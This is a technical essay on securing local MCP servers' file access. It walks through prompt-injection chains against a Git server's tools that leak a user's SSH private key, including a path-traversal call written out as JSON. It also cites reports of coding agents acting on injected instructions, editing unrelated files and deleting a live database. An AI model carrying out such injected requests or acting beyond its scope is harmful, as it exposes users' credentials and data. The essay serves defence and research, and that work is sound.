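The study's main examples come from the reference Git server. To record changes in Git, a user first *stages* a file, which copies its contents into a database inside the repository, and then commits the staged files to the project's history. A *diff* shows the lines that have changed, which for a newly staged text file is every line.

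Until September 2025, the server had a tool called `git_init` for creating repositories. It accepted any path and didn't check where the new repository would be. Suppose a comment in a downloaded file contains an injected instruction, and Ana's assistant follows it:

1. It calls `git_init` with the path `/home/ana/.ssh`, which turns the directory with her keys into a Git repository.
2. It calls `git_add` to stage `id_ed25519`, which is now an ordinary file in that repository.
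3. It calls `git_diff_staged`, and the server returns the private key as newly added text.

The maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-68143, by removing `git_init` in version 2025.9.25. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains that they intended the server to work only on existing repositories. Huang and colleagues found the flaw by reading the code and didn't put it through all three runs. The maintainers credit Yarden Porat with reporting it first.

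The other flaw, CVE-2026-27735, didn't need a new repository. The `git_add` tool takes the path of a repository and a list of files to stage, and it didn't check whether the files were inside the repository. An attacker could therefore get the model to send:

```json
{
  "name": "git_add",
  "arguments": {
    "repo_path": "/home/ana/projects/shop",
    "files": ["../../.ssh/id_ed25519"]
  }
}
```

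The server passed the list to GitPython, a library for working with Git, which read the key and stored its contents in `shop`'s database. A call to `git_diff_staged` then returned those contents. If nobody noticed, the key could also be committed and sent to an outside server the next time Ana uploaded her work.

According to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026), the server has passed the files to Git's own command-line program since version 2026.1.14, and that program rejects paths outside the repository. Huang and colleagues ran their full test on the older version. The same calls returned the planted credential without a sandbox and a permission error with one.

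A third flaw, CVE-2025-68145, kept the `--repository` option from restricting tool calls. The server accepted the option at launch but never compared it with the `repo_path` in later calls. The maintainers fixed this by making the server resolve links in both paths and check that the requested path lies inside the configured one. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists 2025.12.17 as the first safe version, but the release history of *mcp-server-git* has no such version, and the next release after November is 2025.12.18.

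For almost four weeks after that, until 14 January 2026, the server checked `repo_path` correctly but did not check `files`. The call above would have passed, because `shop` was the permitted repository. Even a correct `repo_path` can lead elsewhere, because a repository may contain a `.git` file that points Git to another directory. According to the current README, copied on the directory page *Git*, the server now refuses nested repositories that do this.

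Both of the study's Git flaws became public well after their fixes. The CVE entry for `git_init` appeared on 17 December 2025, twelve weeks after the maintainers removed the tool. The gap for `git_add` was six weeks, according to the publication date in NVD's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026). Someone who updated only in response to advisories would have run the flawed versions during those weeks. The severity scores, 6.5 for `git_init` and 6.4 for `git_add`, are both "medium" and wouldn't have created much urgency either.

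### Why checking one call at a time can miss a disclosure

In the `git_add` attack, neither call looks like key theft on its own. The reply to `git_add` only confirms that the server staged a file, so a filter that searches replies for secrets finds nothing. But staging copies the key's contents into the database inside `shop`, where the tool may read them. The call to `git_diff_staged` names only `shop`, and the server answers it from that database, so it passes a path check.

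The server therefore has to make the check at `git_add`, when it first reads the outside file. With `git_init`, it has to make the check even earlier, because once `.ssh` is a repository, the later calls stay inside it and satisfy a rule that files must belong to the selected repository. The server would have to compare the new repository with the workspace Ana chose at launch before creating anything.

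To cover such cases, Huang and colleagues extend their definition from a single call to a sequence. They combine the effects of all the calls and search all the replies together. But they had to specify the sequence for the Git server themselves, because their program doesn't look for combinations of tools. An automatic filter that kept only tools able to return file contents would have discarded `git_add`. The study may well have missed similar pairs in other servers.

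Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, classify excessive permissions and the chaining of harmless tools as different threats. They propose enforced policies for the first and, for the second, having the host isolate outside material from the model's instructions. The `git_add` attack has features of both, but it is more useful to diagnose it as a missing check, because once `git_add` refuses outside files, the diff cannot contain the key and there is no need to detect the chain.

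### Declaring a file scope for each tool

Much of the difficulty in the study comes from having to guess which files a tool should use. Huang and colleagues suggest that servers declare this in their reply to `tools/list`, in a new field called `fs_scope`. They don't define its format, but for `git_add` on Ana's laptop it might look like this, with `**` standing for everything below a directory:

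```json
{
  "name": "git_add",
  "fs_scope": {
    "read_write": ["/home/ana/projects/shop/**"],
    "read_only": ["/usr/lib/python3/**"]
  }
}
```

The host could show Ana the scope before she approves the tool, then enforce it on the server. This reverses the direction of roots, because the server would declare its required scope to the host. The host can restrict local servers because it starts them. Auditors could also test against the declared scope instead of relying on a language model to infer one.

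The declaration would still be text that the server's developer wrote. If the host only displayed it, a malicious server could declare `shop` and read `.ssh` anyway. If the host enforced it, a careless developer could avoid errors by declaring the whole disk. Such a tool would never exceed its scope by the study's definition, because the declaration would cover everything it could reach. The current Git server comes close to this when Ana leaves out `--repository`, since its README warns how far the tools can then reach. The warning is accurate and useful, but it doesn't reduce the server's access.

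A developer also can't know that Ana's project is in `/home/ana/projects/shop`, so the declaration would need a placeholder, such as "the current workspace", for the host to fill in. The protocol would then still need some version of the information that roots supply today. The declaration would also arrive late, because a local server can answer `tools/list` only once it is running, and by then it normally has all of Ana's permissions. For the declaration to limit the server's access, the host would have to start the server with almost no file access, read the declaration, and restart it with the scope Ana approved.

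Finally, the proposal sets a scope for each tool, but operating systems generally restrict whole processes. Ana's filesystem server runs all its tools in one process, which would need the combined scopes of every tool, so `read_text_file` would run with permission to write. The host could get closer to separate scopes by running two copies of the server. One would have read-only access to `shop` and use the server's `--read-only` option, which removes every tool that can change a file. The other would have write access, and the host could wait to start it until Ana wanted the assistant to edit something.

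## Boundaries enforced by the operating system

Ana's filesystem server can have a perfect path check and still expose her private key, because a library in the same process can open the file without running the check. But the library has to open the file through the kernel, which can deny access. The kernel normally bases access on the user account, so running the server as a separate process doesn't protect the key, as Huang and colleagues point out. A sandbox adds another condition, which the server's code can't skip.

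### Four ways to refuse a file

A *container* gives a program its own directory tree. Docker, a widely used container program, builds this tree from an *image*, a prepared package of the server's program files and libraries, and attaches only the directories named in the launch command. An attached directory is a *bind mount*, which is the real directory rather than a copy, so changes reach Ana's disk immediately. The kernel uses this tree to look up every path the server requests, so if nobody has mounted `/home/ana/.ssh`, the lookup fails with "No such file or directory". Bubblewrap, a smaller Linux program, builds a similar private tree without Docker's images or background service.

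Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, leaves the directory tree alone and refuses access within it. A process needs no administrator rights to use Landlock, but it can restrict only itself and the processes it starts afterwards. Ana's editor could apply it to the server like this:

1. The editor creates a child process, which at first still runs the editor's own launch code.
2. The launch code gives the kernel a list of rules, such as "read and write below `/home/ana/projects/shop`" and "read and execute below `/usr`".
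3. It tells the kernel to apply these rules to its own process.
4. It replaces itself with the server program. The process keeps its restrictions, and so do any processes that the server starts.
5. When the server tries to open the key, the kernel checks Ana's account, which passes, and then looks for a rule on the file or on any directory above it. There is none, so the kernel returns "Permission denied".

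Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a restricted process can add restrictions but never remove any. If the server applied the rules itself, they would still limit the damage from bugs in code it ran afterwards, but a malicious server would leave them out.

Landlock rules only allow access, and a rule on a directory covers everything below it, so it's hard to allow writing to `shop` but not to `shop/.git`. The launch code would have to list each of the other items in `shop`, and the server then couldn't write new files at the top of the project. Salaün also warns that Landlock can't yet restrict some operations, including looking up a file's size and changing its access settings. A malicious server couldn't read Ana's key, but it could loosen the settings on the key and the directories above it so that her colleague Ben could read it from his account.

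Seatbelt is the equivalent on macOS. The launcher starts the server with the `sandbox-exec` command and supplies a *profile*, which lists the operations the kernel should allow or deny on particular paths. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs commands this way on Macs, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. Profiles can contain deny rules, so it is easy to write an exception for a path such as `.git`.

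WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, restricts file access through the runtime, the program that executes WebAssembly code, instead of the kernel. WebAssembly is a portable program format, and programs in it can't call the kernel, only the functions that the runtime provides. WASI's file functions open paths relative to a directory that the program already has open, and at the start it has only those that the runtime opened for it. If the runtime pre-opened `shop`, the server could open `docs/returns.md`, but the runtime would reject `../../.ssh/id_ed25519` because that path leaves the directory. A pre-opened directory is close to a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, since the program can't forge one. The reference filesystem server is written for Node.js, however, so somebody would have to port it to WASI first.

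| | Who sets the rule | When | Can it change while the server runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Whoever writes the launch command | Before the server starts | Docker has no command for adding a mount, so the user needs a new container |
| Landlock | The launcher, or the server itself | Preferably just before the server's code loads | The process can tighten its own rules, but nobody can loosen them |
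| Seatbelt | The launcher, through the profile | When the server starts | The profile stays the same |
| WASI | Whoever starts the runtime | When the server starts | Normally not |

### Ana's server in a container

The maintainers' README for the reference server, copied on the directory page *filesystem*, includes a Docker setup. Ana adapts it to give the server her project, with one directory read-only:

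```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": [
        "run", "-i", "--rm", "--network", "none",
        "--mount",
        "type=bind,src=/home/ana/projects/shop,dst=/projects/shop",
        "--mount",
        "type=bind,src=/home/ana/projects/shop/.git,dst=/projects/shop/.git,ro",
        "mcp/filesystem",
        "/projects"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Each `--mount` connects a directory on the laptop (`src`) to a path in the container (`dst`), and `ro` makes the mount read-only. The last argument, `/projects`, is the server's allowed directory. The `-i` option keeps the server's standard input open so the client can send it messages. Ana added `--network none` herself because this server needs no network connection.

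She chose `.git` because Git runs programs from its `hooks` directory at certain points, such as before each commit. If the assistant could write a hook, Git would later run it outside the container with all of Ana's permissions.

| Request | Server's path check | Kernel, if the request gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/projects/shop/checkout.py` | Allows it | Opens the file |
| Write `/projects/shop/.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Allows it | Refuses, because the mount is read-only |
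| Read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Refuses | Finds no such file |
| Read `/projects/shop/notes.txt`, a link to the key | Refuses, but old versions allowed it | Finds no such file |

The last row shows the link flaw that Beber found. The defective check lets the request through and the kernel follows the link to `/home/ana/.ssh`, but there is nothing at that path in the container's tree. A library that tried to open the key directly would also find nothing.

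The container exposes everything in `shop`, including any copy of the key or hard link to it. It also exposes `.env`, the file with the shop's database password. Ana could hide that file by mounting an empty one over it, since Docker can mount single files as well as directories.

Ana's editor still sends `file:///home/ana/projects/shop` as a root, but the container has no such directory, so the server skips the root and keeps `/projects`. To make roots work, Ana could mount the project at its usual path. If the client then sent `/home/ana` as a root, the server would replace its list with that directory and allow requests for `.ssh`, but it still couldn't reach Ana's `.ssh` directory because only `projects/shop` would be mounted there.

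Ana doesn't have to write the Docker command by hand. ToolHive, Stacklok's program for running MCP servers in containers, lets her pick a directory in a form. It then mounts that directory at `/projects`, read-only or writable, as Stacklok's *Filesystem MCP server guide* describes.

### Folders that change during a session

Roots can change whenever Ana opens or closes a folder, but the sandbox's limits usually can't, because the launcher set them before the server started.

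Shell commands mostly avoid this problem because each one is a new process, whereas an MCP server may run all day. Anthropic says that a change to the permitted paths in Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands applies from the next command.

When Ana closes `payroll` during the long search described earlier, her editor's most direct option is to stop the server and start a new one with only `shop` mounted. This would end the search at once, which changing the roots cannot guarantee in either revision of the protocol. Bühler and colleagues measured only about 150 to 400 milliseconds of extra startup time for most servers in containers, not counting the time to download and install them. But Ana would lose the `shop` part of the search and anything else the server kept only in memory. Servers written for the stateless July 2026 revision should cope better with restarts. An editor could also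 start a new process for every call, though reading fifty files one at a time would then take up to twenty seconds longer.

Alternatively, the editor could mount all of `/home/ana/projects` at the start and use roots to tell the server which parts are open. Ana could then open and close projects without a restart, and `.ssh` would stay out of reach. But closing `payroll` would change only the advisory boundary, and the server process could still read the salaries. This arrangement is reasonable if nothing in the mounted directory is much more sensitive than the rest, which isn't true of Ana's projects.

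A partial solution is for the server to start with access to both projects and use Landlock to give up `payroll` when Ana closes it. The server would have to do this itself, because the editor can't restrict a process that is already running. Files the server had already opened would stay readable, and if Ana reopened `payroll`, the server would need a restart to regain access.

That last property makes a third design possible, in which a *broker*, a separate trusted program, opens files for the server. On Linux, one process can pass an open file to another. The kernel checks permission to read when a process opens a file, not each time it reads, as Salaün explains, so the receiving process can use a file that it couldn't have opened. Ana's editor could act as the broker:

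1. It starts the server in a sandbox that contains the server's program files and none of Ana's projects.
2. The server asks for `docs/returns.md` in `shop`.
3. The editor checks that `shop` is open, then opens the file in a way that can't leave the directory, such as the `openat2` call with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.
4. It passes the open file to the server, which reads it.

When Ana closes `payroll`, the editor immediately starts refusing requests for files there, so the server can't ignore the list of folders. macOS has long used a similar arrangement for sandboxed apps, which gain access to a file when the user picks it in the system's "Open" dialog.

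Existing servers open paths themselves, so developers would have to rewrite their file handling to use the broker. A search through ten thousand files would need ten thousand requests to the broker. The broker must also check paths correctly, because a mistake would expose whatever Ana's account can read. It should hand over files rather than directories, because a server in a simple container might use an open directory to reach the directories above it.

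Restarting seems the best choice for existing servers. It works with unmodified code and removes access completely, and most people don't open and close projects often enough for the delay to matter.

### Manifests and containers in AgentBound

Someone still has to decide what each server may access, and Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound for this. Each server comes with a *manifest*, a file that lists the general kinds of access it needs, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`. The host reads the manifest before starting the server, and the user then approves specific permissions, such as read access to one directory. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the launch.

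AgentBound enforces the approved permissions with a Docker container. It mounts the approved directories, limits network addresses with firewall rules, and passes in only the environment variables on an approved list. Servers need no changes. The setup order looks risky because the container installs the server's package from a public registry before the firewall rules take effect. Packages can run scripts while they install, so a malicious one might be able to send out mounted files then.

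To see whether manifests could be generated automatically, the researchers took the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars, of which they could download 296. A language model drafted five manifests for each server from its code and documentation, and a second model merged them. Of the final manifests, 74.1% included reading files and 49.3% included writing them.

The researchers sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. That figure is based on only 21 decisions (17 acceptances and four rejections), because about 74% of the developers never answered and four discussions were still open. Developers who disliked an automatically generated request may also have been less likely to reply.

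The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%). The rate is high partly because most servers clearly don't need a camera, Bluetooth or most of the other permissions on the list. The complete manifests matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much access.

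These figures don't measure whether a server gets access to the right directories. A manifest that correctly lists file reading still counts as correct even if Ana then approves access to her whole home directory.

In a security test, the researchers wrote a server that steals SSH keys. Without a sandbox, the server stole the key. When the sandbox blocked network access, the server could read the key but couldn't send it. When the sandbox also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key. AgentBound also stopped the disguised Google Maps server from contacting its false address. The container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on Linux, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

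Restricting a server's permissions does not prevent misuse of the permissions it has. One test server's tool description included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. Another server let attackers insert their own commands into database queries. AgentBound stopped neither, because both servers used only resources that their manifests allowed. Similarly, a server with permission to write to `shop` can empty `checkout.py`.

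### Which hosts sandbox their servers

In late 2026, the documentation for VS Code, Claude Code and Codex doesn't describe a sandbox that covers MCP servers by default. The three hosts differ in what they offer:

| Host | Local MCP servers | The host's own shell commands | On Windows, without a Linux environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Sandbox for each server, if the user turns it on | Sandbox available | No sandbox for MCP servers |
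| Claude Code | Outside the built-in sandbox | Sandbox available, off by default | No sandbox |
| Codex | Outside the sandbox, according to an older README | Sandbox on by default | Sandbox for commands |

VS Code added sandboxing for MCP servers in version 1.112, released on 18 March 2026, according to awesome-ai-radar's *VS Code 1.112 Ships MCP Server Sandboxing and Expanded Agent Autonomy*. The user adds `"sandboxEnabled": true` to a server's entry and lists the paths where it may write and the internet domains it may contact. For reading, VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes a list of paths the server may not read, but no list of paths it may. Ana would therefore have to remember to exclude `.ssh`, as the reference's example does, and then `payroll` and anything else she wanted to protect. One VS Code guide states that a sandboxed server can access only the paths that the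 user explicitly permits, but this appears to be wrong for reading.

Turning on the sandbox also makes VS Code approve the server's tool calls automatically. Ana's keys are safer if she has excluded them, but if the server has write access to `shop`, she no longer gets a chance to stop the model from overwriting the wrong file there.

The sandbox option works only in VS Code's own configuration format, not in the portable `.mcp.json` format, which the newer Copilot harness reads directly. VS Code forwards some servers from its own format to that harness, but the reference doesn't specify whether the sandbox still applies to them.

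In Claude Code, local MCP servers run with the user's full access even when the sandbox is on, and Anthropic states this clearly. Users who want a boundary can put the whole of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. They can also wrap a single server in the sandbox runtime, the separate program on which Claude Code's sandbox is built:

```sh
srt --settings shop-server.json mcp-server-filesystem /home/ana/projects/shop
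```

The settings file names the paths and domains. In an example from Gradion AI, it stops a web-fetching server from reading `.env` files and limits the server to two domains. According to Anthropic, the runtime on Linux grants write access only to paths that already exist, so a server couldn't write to an allowed directory that Ana creates later. Claude Code's shell sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including credential files. Like VS Code's option, it protects files from changes better than from disclosure unless the user adds rules to restrict reading.

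OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide for Codex explains that the sandbox covers the commands the agent starts, such as Git or test programs, but doesn't mention MCP servers. An older change to the Codex documentation, *Update README.md (#2564)*, states that trusted MCP tool calls intentionally run outside the sandbox, because users have chosen those tools and the tools often need outside services. OpenAI may have changed this since.

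Codex can, however, tell a server what its sandbox permits. *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata* (Vaughan, 2026) shows an example server that receives the list of writable directories and refuses to write elsewhere. If Ana changes the permissions during a session, later calls include the new list. This is a more up-to-date version of roots, but it is just as advisory because the server does the checking. The example also has the reference server's old prefix flaw, because it tests paths with `path.startsWith(root)`.

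### What gets past a sandbox

File rules don't restrict network access. A server that can read `shop` and reach the internet can send the project's files anywhere, and 83.1% of the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated included outgoing connections. A list of permitted domains reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as `github.com` lets a program send stolen data out, because anyone can have an account there. By default, Anthropic's filter also accepts the domain name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach a different site by giving a permitted name.

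Credentials often reach a server through environment variables, which are text values a program receives when it starts. They aren't files, so hiding `.ssh` and `.env` doesn't protect them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that containers inherit no credentials or variables from the host machine. This keeps out the ones a server doesn't need, but a server that calls a paid web service still needs that service's key. OpenAI warns in instructions for running agents that code the agent writes can read a key in its environment.

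Claude Code works around this for shell commands with a method Anthropic calls masking. The command receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key, so it can't leak the key. When the command contacts an approved site, a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key. The same method should suit MCP servers, most of which need a key only to send requests.

A mount can also expose far more than the user intended. If Ana mounted `/home` to save typing, the server might be able to read files that her own account can't. In Docker's usual setup on Linux, a program that runs as the administrator inside a container has the administrator's access to mounted files, including Ben's private notes. Mounting Docker's control socket, the file through which programs send commands to Docker, is worse because the server could use it to start a second container with the entire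 disk mounted.

Write access to a project can also let an attack escape the sandbox, though not immediately. Ana protected `.git`, and the sandbox runtime blocks writes to Git hooks and shell startup files in the project directory by default. But Ana also runs the shop's own code, so if an injected instruction got the assistant to add a few lines to `checkout.py`, they would run with her full permissions the next time she tested the shop. No sandbox around the server can prevent this while the server is allowed to edit code. Ana has to review the changes or run her tests in a sandbox as well.

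Finally, the sandbox can fail. Containers share the laptop's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or in Docker may let a server escape. Salaün lists one such bug in Landlock, since fixed, that let a process gain access by renaming or linking files after somebody had moved a directory out of a mount. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates the server more strongly, but it uses more memory and usually starts more slowly.

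A sandbox may also fail to start without the user noticing. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs its shell commands without the sandbox unless the user has changed a setting. Landlock's sample code prints a message and continues if the kernel doesn't support Landlock. Refusing to start would be safer for a server that handles untrusted material.

Ana can test the sandbox by starting the same container with `ls` in place of the server and having it list the directory `/home/ana/.ssh`. If the mounts are right, `ls` will report that there is no such directory. Asking the assistant for a forbidden file isn't a good test, because the server's own path check may refuse the request before the sandbox is tested.

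## Whether an advisory root provides least privilege

Ana's editor can send the address of `shop` to a server in a container or to one that runs with all her permissions. Both servers get the same message, but only the second can read her private key. The argument that roots don't provide least privilege has three premises:

1. Least privilege concerns what a program can do, not what anyone asks it to do.
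2. A local server's permissions depend on its user account and any sandbox around it.
3. Declaring a root changes neither the account nor the sandbox.

Therefore, a root alone leaves the server with as much privilege as it had before.

A server with a root can still satisfy least privilege. A backup program that needs all of Ana's files does so without any limit, and a server in a well-chosen sandbox does so whether or not the editor sends roots.

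### Can a declaration change permissions?

The premise about accounts and sandboxes is slightly incomplete, because a server can also give up permissions itself, for instance with Landlock, or get access through another program, such as a broker that opens files for it. But in each case, some program has to do more than send or receive a list of directories.

An editor could use its list of open folders to decide which directories to mount in a container and to answer `roots/list`. The kernel would then keep the server away from Ana's key even if the editor stopped answering `roots/list`, but if the server ran outside the container, the root wouldn't keep it away from anything. The official TypeScript library "never enforces the list on either side", according to the Model Context Protocol guide.

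The best counterexample is a server that receives `shop` as a root and then uses Landlock to give up access to everything else it doesn't need. The declaration does lead to reduced privilege here, but the protection comes from the server's code, since another server could receive the same message and give up nothing. This design would also fit poorly with the July 2026 revision, in which a server can request roots only during a call and would have its full permissions until then.

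### Limiting the model instead of the server

The premise about what a program can do is easier to challenge, because it doesn't specify which program Ana wants to limit. Saltzer and Schroeder apply least privilege to "every program and every user". The model can open files on Ana's laptop only through the server, so it is in effect the server's user. If the server rejects every path outside `shop`, the model can do less than the server can, and less than it could without the check.

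Saltzer and Schroeder call a similar arrangement a *protected subsystem*. Only the subsystem's own programs can reach its data directly, and everyone else has to go through specified entry points. For Ana's model, the entry points are the server's tools. The comparison isn't exact, because other programs under Ana's account can open the same files, but this doesn't matter if the model can't use those programs.

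The objection therefore succeeds for the model, even though the server keeps all its own permissions.

### The confused deputy

The server needs a check because it uses its own permissions to carry out requests from elsewhere. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a directory called `SYSX`. The operating system let the compiler write to any file in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, `BILL`, which was also in `SYSX`, and the compiler overwrote it.

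Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission to write in `SYSX`, and no way to specify which to use. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its developers wrote it, but became a problem when the compiler got the extra permission.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition with four conditions. A user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Whether Ana's server meets these conditions depends on who counts as the user:

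- **An outsider who plants an instruction in a downloaded file.** The outsider can't read Ana's key, but the server can. If the model passes the instruction on and the server returns the key, all four conditions hold, provided that text in a file counts as a request.
- **Ana.** The definition doesn't apply, because she is allowed to read her own key.
- **The model.** The answer depends on which files the model is entitled to use, and the operating system has no record of this. A root could supply one by naming `shop`.

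(The Model Context Protocol security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack on servers that handle logins to other companies' services.)

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker's request reaches an agent inside a document, an email or a tool's response, and that the agent's decision to act on it is probabilistic. Ana could test her assistant with a planted comment and see it refuse, but she could still lose her key the next time.

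In tests reported in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), injected text presented an unauthorised action as part of the task. On average, 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials, and 12 cheaper models did so in 60.3%. The tests blocked the actions, so these figures measure only attempts. Mellafe Zuvic also audited three sets of software for building agents (LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments). All three let developers choose which tools the model gets, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. Giving a model `read_text_file` without checking paths makes the same mistake.

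Hardy doubted that checking file names would have fixed the compiler. The compiler couldn't refuse all other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file to `SYSX`. A list of allowed directories doesn't need those updates because it blocks everything it doesn't name, including `payroll`, but it can still block legitimate work outside the project.

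Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which both identify a file and authorise its use. Without them, the system needs one mechanism to tell a program which file to use and another to authorise access. A root does only the first. The broker described earlier comes closer to Hardy's remedy, because an open file it passes to the server does both. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access-control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different.

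### Complete mediation

The protection a path check provides depends on how consistently the server applies it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the standard *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A server that checks paths properly in thirteen tools but not in a fourteenth doesn't meet this standard, because an injected instruction can get the model to use the fourteenth.

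Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and say that remembered results must be updated systematically whenever someone's authority changes. A cached list of roots can also become outdated, and neither the November 2025 nor the July 2026 revision guarantees that the list is current when the server uses it.

Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which Ana's server doesn't have. A call prompted by her question and one prompted by a planted comment arrive from the same client in the same format. The server has to apply the same rule to both, so a call prompted by the comment can reach every file that a call prompted by Ana's question can.

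The rule must also be outside the model's control. Mellafe Zuvic argues that otherwise an injection able to corrupt a call could corrupt the rule too. The list of roots usually meets this requirement, because the editor takes it from the folders Ana has opened. The server's configuration may not meet it if it is in `.mcp.json` inside `shop`, because the assistant can edit that file through the filesystem server and name a different program to run. The editor would then start that program the next time it loaded the file, unless it first asked Ana to approve the change.

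If all these conditions hold, Ana can see what the root contributes by changing one part at a time. If she keeps the root and removes the check, the model can get her key. If she removes the root, names `shop` on the command line and keeps the check, the server still refuses. The guarantee therefore comes from the check, which uses the root only as the directory to check against. That directory can be wrong, as when Ana starts Claude Code in her home directory.

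### What each arrangement protects

The table compares three arrangements, assuming that the model has no other tools for reaching Ana's files. In all three, her editor has declared `shop` as a root. In "Root only", the server has no working path check. In "Root and correct check", every tool checks its paths correctly, but the server process still has Ana's permissions. In "Sandbox", the server runs in the container described earlier, with `shop` mounted, `.git` read-only and no network connection. The table assumes that this server has no working path check either, so that it shows the effect of the sandbox alone.

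| Threat | Root only | Root and correct check | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken model | Can damage any file that Ana can change | Can damage only `shop` | Can damage only `shop`, except `.git` |
| Model under prompt injection | Can read Ana's key and change her other files | Can read and change only `shop` | Can read only `shop` and change it, except `.git` |
| Server with a faulty check | Requests that exploit the flaw can leave `shop` | Correcting the flaw keeps requests in `shop` | Requests that exploit the flaw still can't leave `shop` |
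| Malicious server | Has all of Ana's permissions | Has all of Ana's permissions | Can read only `shop` and change it, except `.git` |

Suppose the model confuses two projects and tries to write the shop's test data over `payroll/salaries.csv`. If a root is the only safeguard, the write succeeds. The client sends the root to the server, so the model may never see it. Including it in the prompt might help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their scope on harmless tasks, found that stating the permitted scope in the prompt changed the test, because agents could match their actions to the text instead of inferring the limits. But a scope stated in the prompt is still only an advisory boundary for the model.

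A correct check or a sandbox prevents the write to `payroll`, but neither protects `checkout.py` from a bad edit. In tests reported in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. When asked to delete an irrelevant file, some removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which files the program imported. Directory limits can't prevent these mistakes if all the files are in the same project. With the sandbox, Ana could at least restore any work she had committed, because the server can't write to `.git`.

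With only a root, a prompt injection planted in a comment can get the model to request Ana's private key, and the server returns it. A correct check refuses the request, and in the sandbox the key isn't there to read. With either safeguard, the model can still read the database password in `.env` and add harmful code to `checkout.py`, which Ana may later run with her full permissions.

The server has no network connection, but that doesn't keep the password secret either. The model could copy it into a web page in `shop`, and the outsider could read it after Ana next published the site. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks through a channel that is both authorised and visible from outside. To stop this leak, Ana would have to keep the password out of the sandbox or have something examine what the model writes.

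**Server with a faulty check.** A faulty check still catches many accidents because most wrong paths don't trigger the flaw, but an attacker can look for paths that do, as Huang and colleagues did in some of their tests. Once the developer corrects the flaw, requests stay in `shop`, but Ana can't easily tell whether other flaws remain. Even Mellafe Zuvic's program for authorising agents' calls had such a bug in an early version. It accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount because the comparison with the maximum didn't reject it. The sandbox protects the key whether or not the server's check is faulty, because it doesn't rely on that check.

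A malicious server can ignore the root. Even with a correct check in every tool, it can read Ana's key when it starts, so the checks add no protection. The sandbox stops it from reading the key, but the server can still corrupt the project, give the model false file contents, or hide harmful code in files that Ana will run. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends running local servers in a sandbox "with minimal default privileges".

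The server's check, if correct, protects Ana almost as well as the sandbox does when the model is mistaken or manipulated. She needs the sandbox if the server itself may be faulty or malicious, because she can't rely on its code. She therefore has to decide whether she trusts the developer's competence as well as their honesty.

Using both the check and the sandbox is better. The check can respond when Ana closes a folder, which a fixed mount can't do, and the sandbox limits the damage if the check has a bug. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this kind of *separation of privilege*, in which access depends on two conditions, so that no single accident or deception can expose the data.

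### Preventing accidents and inviting risks

The maintainers defend roots as a way to prevent accidents with trusted servers. This is worthwhile, since least privilege is also mainly meant to limit the damage from accidents. But Saltzer and Schroeder exclude features "usable only for mistake prevention" from their definition of protection. They acknowledge that such features may work well enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but they still consider it a mistake to claim that a system with only these features provides security. By this standard, a root can save Ana's payroll file from a model's mistake if the server stays within it, but it isn't a security control on the server.

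*SNARE* (2026) refers to incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases. Bühler and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a live database at the software company Replit during a freeze on changes, and they also mention that Google's Gemini CLI deleted files. A list of directories wouldn't have prevented the Replit accident, because the agent had access to the database itself.

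These sources show the danger is real, but they don't show how often a root would help. That depends on how many accidents affect files outside the open project and how many servers check their roots. There seems to be no published comparison of accidents with and without roots.

The opposing argument is that people may take more risks if they mistake a root for an enforced boundary. Adobe's instructions for managing roots end with the assurance that the client "now manages secure resource boundaries effectively", although the steps only involve editing a list and notifying the server. Someone who believed this might install a server without vetting it, or approve its calls without reading them.

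Researchers call this effect *risk compensation*, and some use it to explain why drivers may go faster when they wear seatbelts. No study seems to have tested it for roots, and the closest evidence in computing concerns antivirus software:

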